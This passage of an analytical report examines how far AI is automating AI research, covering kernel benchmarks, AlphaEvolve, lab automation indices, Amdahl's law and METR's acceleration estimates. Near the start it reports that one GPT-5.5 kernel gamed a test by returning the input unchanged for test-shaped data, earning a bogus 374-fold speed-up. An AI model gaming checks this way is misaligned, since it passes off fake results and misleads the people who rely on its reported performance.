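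Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison, but the extra inputs also exposed some cheating. One of GPT-5.5's kernels was for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input had the same shape as the test data, the kernel returned it unchanged. The original test used no negative numbers, so the output was correct, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speed-up.

Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, and found that GPT-5.5's kernels used less than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the complete models. A fast kernel that needs extra memory can be useless in a training run that already fills its chips' memory. However, each AI model wrote its kernels without feedback and was scored on the best of five attempts. An agent that could time its code and revise it would probably do better.

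Even a kernel that is really faster may save little time overall. If an operation takes up a share s of the running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the saving is

s × (1 − 1/σ).

Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the single operations they tested. On 22 of 56 problems, its kernel was faster than the best available version, with a median speed-up of 1.235×. Speeding up an operation that takes 3% of the running time by that factor reduces the total running time by 0.6%.

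They then profiled real models to find out which kernels took up the time. They counted matrix multiplication, attention and convolution as already optimal, because these come from heavily tuned expert libraries. The last column below gives each model's maximum speedup if the improvable kernels took no time, which is 1 / (1 − the improvable kernels' original share of the runtime).

| Workload | Time in expert-tuned kernels | Time in improvable kernels | Greatest possible speed-up |
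|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Recommender system, in training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| Recommender system, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% | 2.39 |

With GPT-5.6's success rate and median speed-up, the realistic saving on the language models is only about 0.7 to 1.3%. Agarwal and colleagues' table gives 1.3 to 2.5%, but those numbers match the better results on kernels for recommender systems. There, GPT-5.6 sped up one operation almost sevenfold by combining eight table lookups in a single kernel, an opportunity that doesn't exist in language models.

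These estimates assume that AI can't improve on the experts' own kernels, which was no longer a safe assumption by November 2026. In ForgeKernel, one agent plans a kernel's overall structure and another writes the code. The agents can run, time and disassemble a fast existing kernel, but they can't see its source code. When the coding agent gets stuck, the planning agent reconsiders the structure. A successful kernel becomes the baseline for the next run. The system also keeps notes on how the hardware behaves, each backed by a separate experiment on the chip.

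ForgeKernel, which used Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, matched or beat the existing kernel in 25 of 29 configurations on Nvidia chips, with an average gain of 10%. The comparison included kernels from leading expert libraries for matrix multiplication and attention, which Agarwal and colleagues had set aside. If every expert-tuned kernel in the 14-billion-parameter model ran 10% faster, running the model would take about 7% less time, a saving several times the earlier estimate.

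That saving is calculated from kernel timings, not measured on a whole model. The 10% is also somewhat generous, because it uses the best run for each configuration and because some of the baseline kernels came from other AI systems rather than human experts. ForgeKernel's special design is not the main reason for the result. Chen and colleagues report that even a simple agent loop now beats experts on many operations, and ForgeKernel's gain over a general-purpose coding agent was at most 9.5%.

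PyTorch and expert kernels both keep improving, so a speed-up over either does not show how much room for improvement remains. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) instead scores kernels against the limits of the hardware. It also criticises KernelBench for using models that are no longer state of the art and problems that do not require a chip's newest features. If the best systems all reached the hardware limit, their scores would show that kernels were no longer a source of progress.

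### Communication between chips

CommBench extends this kind of testing to several chips and, for some tasks, several nodes. Its 101 tasks include adding up numbers held on different chips, sending tokens to the right experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and overlapping communication with calculation. The model being tested fills in the missing part of a program, and a hidden script compiles and runs it on real hardware. Ma and colleagues count a solution as competitive if it reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version.

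With only one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 did best, writing correct programs for 57.4% of the tasks and competitive ones for 30.7%. When Ma and colleagues gave two cheaper models the same budget in dollars, enough for several rounds of corrections, both overtook it. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 66.3% of the tasks and was competitive on 45.5%. All three models now have successors, so current scores are probably higher.

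Retries helped much less with software a model did not know. Five rounds raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate from 19.8% to 41.6%, but it still solved none of the tasks that used MSCCL++, a specialised communication library, and only 4% of those that used another, ThunderKittens. Ma and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. GPT-5.5 solved 54% of the ThunderKittens tasks at the first attempt, so the gap is not permanent for language models.

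*FastKernels* (2026) lists a second multi-chip benchmark, ParallelKernelBench, and notes that both it and CommBench score each program in isolation. In a training run, many programs share the same chips and network links, and a program that runs fast alone may slow the others down. A high score would therefore show that an agent can write a cluster's communication code, but not that it can keep the cluster running well.

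### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google has reported results from its own production systems. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores them. The models then use the scores to write the next versions, and the cycle repeats, according to Google Cloud.

AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster by finding a better way to divide large multiplications into small ones. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By the formula above, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a heavily tuned attention kernel, by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says this kind of optimisation now takes days of automated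 experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

The second use was scheduling, or deciding which machine in a data centre runs which job. Poor decisions waste capacity, because a machine with free memory but no free processors can't accept another job. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's solution as a simple formula for rating how well a machine suits a job. Google says the formula recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

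AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary logic in an arithmetic circuit for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, although engineers had already optimised the circuit. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct and included it in an upcoming design. Simplifying a circuit whose correct behaviour is already known is a small part of chip design, which also involves deciding what a new chip should do.

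All these figures come from Google, but they are modest enough to be fairly believable. Google Cloud makes a much larger claim in its marketing, saying that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its models. The two results are compatible, because Google's engineers had spent years on Gemini's training code, and a company with less experience in training models may have left far more room for improvement.

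### Anthropic's training-code task

The same difference helps explain a striking result from a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

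Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. It considers comparisons between models, and between models and a person on the same task, more informative. These comparisons show very fast progress, although Anthropic doesn't give a time limit for Claude or estimate what an expert could reach in a week.

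The task also leaves out most of the layers above the kernel. The model is small, so nobody has to divide it among thousands of chips. Anthropic fixes the goal and the checks in advance, and a failed attempt wastes only a short run. The result is good evidence that Claude can optimise a training program, but the 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide to how much one such improvement helps once experts have already worked on the code.

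### Easy to measure, expensive to get wrong

Optimisation looks ideal for AI because a program's speed is easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. ForgeKernel and AlphaEvolve fit this expectation, since both tried many versions and kept the fastest.

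But checking is harder than it looks. For two days, Agarwal and colleagues counted as their best result a kernel whose output rows summed to 384 instead of 1. KernelBench accepts any output within a fixed distance of the correct one, and the correct values were so small that all zeros would have passed. The team found ten of its own measurement errors in 19 experiments, and two of these errors had hidden real improvements. Zhang and colleagues showed that better tests can fix such problems, but someone has to find each problem first.

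Others doubt that success with kernels will carry over to whole clusters, because agents have few examples to learn from. Ma and colleagues say that communication code lacks large, realistic datasets that models can learn from and run. One researcher Owen interviewed had to reverse-engineer chips to write faster code for them. New tools cause a similar problem. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* notes that three of the human speed records depended on FlexAttention, a programming tool outside the tested models' knowledge.

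This shortage may be less serious inside an AI company, which can train its agents on its own code, failure logs and past repairs. Outside benchmark builders cannot see those records, so public scores may understate what a company's agents can do. Agents can also gather knowledge themselves, as ForgeKernel does by running experiments on the chip. Scarce data therefore seems more likely to delay automation by months than to prevent it, although Jurkovic's 12 days looks optimistic for the parts involving clusters.

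The damage from mistakes is a more lasting obstacle. If a fault spoils a run on 10,000 chips for a day before anyone notices, it wastes 240,000 chip-hours, about 140 times what Fable 5's speedrun used. ForgeKernel can discard a hundred bad kernels with little loss, but nobody can try a hundred ways of recovering a full-scale run. Companies therefore have good reason to keep people in charge of such decisions even when agents do most of the diagnosis. In the incident at Anthropic, the engineer chose to give Claude access to the cluster, and at Google the chip's designers checked AlphaEvolve's circuit before using it.

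In 2024, the researchers in Owen's study expected monitoring training runs to be among the easier tasks to automate because it is repetitive, though it may require high reliability. They found organising distributed training harder to judge, because few of its details appear in models' training data and it was unclear how much that would matter. Epoch AI's newer task list also separates monitoring runs from keeping large clusters healthy and quickly recoverable. An agent might well take over monitoring years before anyone trusts it to maintain the clusters.

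### Ceilings and growth spurts

Even if agents master all of this work, some of it can contribute only a limited amount to AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, or half of what the hardware allows, and so can be made at most twice as fast. Similarly, where communication takes 47% of the running time, removing it entirely would make the run about 1.9 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 1.89).

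A limit also arises when AI improves only part of a process. Suppose training needs two kinds of algorithm and their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two kinds, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Efficiency is the inverse of the computing power required. If A₁ and A₂ are both 1, each part needs one unit of computing power, the total is two units, and A is 0.5. If AI then raises A₂ tenfold, the second part needs 0.1 units, the total falls to 1.1, and A rises to 0.91, about 1.8 times its old value. Even if the second part needed no computing power, the total would still be one unit, so no improvement in A₂ can more than double A.

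The gains also shrink long before A reaches the limit. At the start, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises A by about 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% raises A by only about 0.09%. Doubling A₂ from 10 to 20 would raise A by less than 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues think this pattern is likely to produce "growth spurts" in AI progress. AI first speeds up the parts of development that are easy to check. Training becomes cheaper, the same budget buys a more capable model, and that model finds further savings, so progress accelerates for a time. Once the easy parts cost so little that they hardly affect the total cost, progress slows unless AI also begins to improve the difficult parts. During the spurt, a company's measurements could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

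In the equation, the division between easy and difficult parts is fixed, but in practice it may change. Agarwal and colleagues placed matrix multiplication among the parts that AI could not improve, and ForgeKernel improved some of it within two months. A kernel's ceiling also depends on the calculation it performs. One of GPT-5.6's kernels saved time on a matrix multiplication by calculating only half of the result, because the other half was zero. New chips also raise the ceiling.

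Changing the calculation itself offers far more room for efficiency gains than optimising kernels does. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress made training to GPT-2's level of error 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of every kernel, the most their example allows, would equal about nine months of algorithmic progress.

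## How much is automated now, and how much faster research goes

Premise 3 is that full automation multiplies research effort, because a company can run far more AI researchers than it can hire. No company has fully automated its research, but two have reported how much AI labour they already use. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days for each day its research staff worked, up from less than one before June. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* METR estimates that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, whereas both companies would be moving several times as fast as before if research sped up in proportion to the number of workers.

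### The share of the work that AI does

Automation is easiest to measure in coding. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that are never merged. People wrote only part of the rest, because some of it came from other software and Anthropic's tracking system misses some of Claude's lines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure that AI generates half of the company's new code.

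Epoch AI's task list, described earlier, was a first attempt to cover all of an AI researcher's tasks, most of which do not end in merged code. Economists usually study automation with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. One task in its entry for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which would cover almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's staff defined tasks much more narrowly, splitting one whenever they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times, and then rated each task from 0 to 5.

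| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work itself, as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
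| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index puts 26% of the company's AI research at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. This means Claude "led" about a quarter of the work and did large pieces of roughly another two thirds while someone directed it closely.

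A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index will be too high, but the trend could still be right as long as the bias stays the same.

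The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also look more sudden than it was. The scale has only six levels, so Claude can get better at a task for months before the task moves up a level. If a large share of Anthropic's tasks were just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude would have moved many of them to level 4 at about the same time. The index could later stall for the same reason, if the next group of tasks is much further below level 4.

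OpenAI used Epoch AI's list differently, to sort the text its coding agents produce. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. The small share alone proves little, since deciding to scale up a method may take one paragraph while the code for it takes thousands of lines, but it fits OpenAI's account that people still choose the priorities.

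When OpenAI announced that it had its research intern, it also reported that over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction. The figure excludes failed tasks and tasks whose outcome an automatic classifier could not determine. It also counts a one-line hint the same as a complete change of plan, so it can't be used to work out how much of the researchers' time the agents saved.

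Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose more than a dozen other metrics, because none is reliable alone. Some measure what AI could do, such as test scores and randomised trials comparing people with AI. Others measure changes inside a company: how researchers divide their time, how many researchers it employs, where its computing power goes, and how much of its research spending goes to capital instead of labour. The capital share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips for training. Replacement would be a more convincing explanation if the number of researchers also fell.

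The paper also proposes metrics for oversight, such as how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how many errors reviewers miss. If both rose together, that would be a warning sign. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest companies could report it confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to report the share of technical advances that AI produced. That share would bear more directly on premise 3 than a share of code or tasks, although someone would have to decide who deserves credit for each advance.

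### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, mentioned earlier, explains how a large automated share can go with a small speed-up. Suppose a project takes one year. AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at the old pace. The project now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI does 80% of the work on a one-year project ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, and research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did that 80% instantly, the project would still take 0.2 years, so the speed-up can't exceed 5. If AI instead does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the speed-up is 5.3, so automating another tenth of the project helps more than making the automated part infinitely fast.

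The law also explains why people who work with fast AI can feel permanently behind. In the example, the human part took 20% of the time before automation and takes 71% afterwards (0.2 / 0.28). OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of its researchers' effort. This is already happening at Anthropic, where review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

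Anthropic's index gives a rough sense of scale. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the pace of the 64% on which it collaborates, a one-year project would take 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42 years, a speed-up of 2.4 times. These figures are only illustrative, because Amdahl's law requires shares of the time that work took before automation, while the index measures shares of tasks. A quarter of the tasks could have taken a tenth of the time, or half of it.

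### A softer ceiling

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but real research is more flexible. If experiments take almost no time or resources, a team that once could test only three ideas can test thirty, and it will need less judgement, which is scarce, to find a good one.

Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, tasks can't replace each other at all. The higher it is, the more a surplus of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another, and at 1 or above the ceiling disappears. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of AI research in which AI can do a share a of the tasks and only people can do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, the most research the company can do, as a multiple of what its people could do alone, is

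ceiling = (1 / (1 − a))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

With 90% of tasks automated and no substitution, the ceiling is 10. At Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, it is about 370.

The factor of 370 is the product of two effects. First, researchers stop doing the automated tasks and concentrate on the remaining tenth, so each human task gets ten times as much labour as before. Under Amdahl's law, this would be the only gain. Second, the abundance of everything else partly makes up for the shortage of human work. This multiplies the gain by a further 10^(σ / (1 − σ)), or about 37, for a total of 10 × 37 = 370.

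| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with no substitution | Ceiling at an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 |

The larger numbers assume unlimited AI labour, so no company would get near them soon. Tadepalli's model also has a formula for a limited supply. With 90% of tasks automated and AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce, research capacity is 11 times what people could do alone, barely more than the 10 that Amdahl's law would give. At a ratio of 100 it is 68 times, and at 1,000 it is about 210 times. Substitution therefore adds little until AI labour is well over ten times the human workforce. The estimate by Chan, Winter and colleagues quoted earlier, of millions of AI researchers against thousands of human ones, implies a ratio of about 1,000. OpenAI's ratio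 in August was about 3, if an agent's day is counted as equal to a person's, which may well be wrong.

The figure of 370 is also very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 the ceiling would be 100, and at 0.7 it would be about 2,150. Nobody knows the elasticity well enough to choose between these values, and it may differ from one task to another. A team can test ideas by brute force instead of selecting them carefully when each test takes half an hour on one chip, as each did for the automated alignment researchers. It can't do the same for decisions about a full-scale training run. Tadepalli's model also deliberately leaves out experimental compute and covers only whether AI can replace human thinking.

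The model lends support to premise 3 under full automation, but less under partial automation. Once AI can do every task, adding AI workers increases research effort without being limited by the number of human researchers. If AI can do only 90% of tasks, the same AI workers multiply research effort by somewhere between 10 and a few hundred, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

### Why the last tasks matter so much

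Going from 90% to 95% automated halves the work that only people can do. This doubles the ceiling on research speed if tasks can't replace each other, and raises it almost sixfold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.61. Going from 50% to 55% raises the ceiling by only 11% if tasks can't replace each other and 31% at the higher elasticity. An index of automation could therefore climb steadily for years while research speeds up only modestly, and the last few points could then speed it up enormously.

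The last tasks to be automated are also likely to be the hardest. Both companies say people are still needed to judge which problems to work on, which results to believe, and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested a small part of this by searching its researchers' sessions with Claude for moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's choice with the researcher's. Across 129 such moments, it judged Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

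These cases were chosen because the researcher had made a poor choice in each one. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestion only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that newer models are better than older ones at spotting a way out of a mistake, but not that they have better judgement than the people they work with. Even so, asking Claude for a second opinion at the right moments would help a researcher avoid some wasted days.

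Another Anthropic experiment suggests how little time the human part of a project can take. It tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude-based agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

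However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Somebody then has to work out why and decide what to try next, which is human work that the original project did not include. Human work can also grow if agents write eight times as much code, because people then have eight times as much to review unless they hand over the reviewing too. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on its website. The rest would still have reached users without better human review.

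Some human tasks will disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarising results, which AI systems may not need if they can share information in other ways. It also warns that AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out the most important changes. So what "90% automated" means depends on which list of tasks is used and when it was written.

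Anthropic argues that it doesn't matter much whether Claude acquires good research taste. If people spend their time on the small share of work that sets direction and Claude does the rest, each person directs far more research than before, and progress still accelerates. This follows from the formula, but only up to the ceiling. Acceleration could continue without people only if AI did the last tasks as well.

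### More output, more productive researchers

Companies measure AI's benefit in three ways: how much researchers produce, how valuable their work is, and how fast AI capabilities improve. The first figure is usually the largest and the easiest to obtain, and journalists often report it as if it measured how fast capabilities improve.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Its staff thought Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

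A comment on a forum post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to estimate productivity from the eightfold figure, shows why the two can differ so much. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the rest and finish twice as many projects, producing only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means that AI also sped up the rest of the work, that the rest took up much less than half the time, or that each project now uses more code.

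The last explanation must account for part of it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No one would have assigned a person to it for that long, so Anthropic did not save four years of research, though it did get more reliable software. Another commenter on Kwa's post described a similar pattern in product development, where their team could test more ideas for less money but found good ones about as often as before.

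OpenAI reports that each of its active experimenters ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. This spending shows that researchers find agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much agents speed up research.

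Estimates of productivity come mostly from asking staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A METR survey found smaller self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

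Self-reported speedups have risen very quickly. The forum post *wunan's shortform* quotes an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speedup of two times and an average of over three times. By October 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a speedup of about twelve times with the best internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express attributes these figures to informal Slack polls and interviews. METR considered them very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

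The best-known controlled study supports this caution. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were far weaker than today's, so the 19% figure no longer applies, but developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers did not want to do some of their tasks without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial that leaves them out will underestimate the benefit.

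Surveys matter more as benchmarks saturate. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model could easily replace an entry-level researcher, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of the survey. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before replacing anyone.

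### Whether progress has doubled

The pace of progress is the measure most relevant to takeoff, but outsiders can hardly observe it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The 1.9-fold acceleration mentioned earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

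METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the share was exactly 80%, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would have been 1.18 times as fast as before. Since the actual pace was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 / 1.18). AI's total effect could be larger, because Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in the earlier period.

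A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true. By Amdahl's law, speeding up about half of the work twelvefold makes the whole 1.9 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to computing power. If that half continued at its old pace at Anthropic, progress from algorithms must have been 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9. METR's result therefore does not refute the staff's claim of a twelvefold gain, though these calculations cannot show that the claim is right.

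Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

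METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may be improving faster than on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work but gets free access to AI companies' models.

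The result surprised some experts. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

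Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of progress. METR disputes part of that assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It also found that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks that, on her reading of Anthropic's safety policy, the company has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

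After only twelve months, a sustained doubling in the rate of progress can look the same as a one-time jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year. If one unusually good model adds an extra 9 points and everything else continues as before, the index rises by 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual rate, and by 10 again the next year. A sustained doubling would add about 20 points every year.

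Anthropic's released models would fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview as the unusually good model. According to thezvi, the internal models make this explanation untenable because they continue along the steeper line. Anthropic finished training the only three recent internal models between July and October 2026. They make a lasting change more likely than a single jump, but three models from about four months are a short record for predicting another year at the same pace.

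## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

AI companies have kept adding staff and chips while AI has been speeding up their research, so we can't tell from a doubled pace at Anthropic whether AI could keep progress accelerating by itself. Under premise 4 it could, even on a fixed stock of hardware. The main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Automated research accelerates only if its AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

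### Two feedback loops

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought points out that AI improving AI is only one example of a positive feedback loop. Such loops do not necessarily accelerate. Interest on a savings account earns further interest, but at a fixed rate the balance takes as long to double the tenth time as it did the first.

Economists usually describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

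yearly gain in A = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponents λ and 1 − β are elasticities, which give the percentage by which a result changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If λ is 0.7, for example, 1% more effort raises annual progress by only about 0.7%, perhaps because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

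β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a field that has doubled its efficiency also doubles its yearly gain, so it keeps growing by the same percentage. If β is 1, the yearly gain stays the same size, and percentage growth halves each time efficiency doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues identify two feedback loops in AI research. In the first, what researchers already know affects how much they discover next. The elasticity of this loop, 1 − β, would have to exceed 1 to cause acceleration on its own. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research effort. In the second loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find further improvements now that it does some of the research. Progress accelerates if the elasticities of the two loops add up to more than 1.

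Chan and colleagues work out the total for full automation with a fixed stock of chips. If new software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises in proportion to A. The second loop then has an elasticity of λ, and the condition for acceleration is

(1 − β) + λ > 1, which simplifies to λ > β.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), because the larger workforce raises it by a factor of 2^λ and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by a factor of 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ / β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

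Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. If β is 0.8, r is 1.25, and the next two doublings take about 10.4 and 9.1 months. If β is 1.25, r is 0.8, and the next two doublings take about 14.3 and 17 months. In the second case, progress keeps slowing but never stops. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

The step from A to E is less certain when better software produces smarter AI researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A in that case, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

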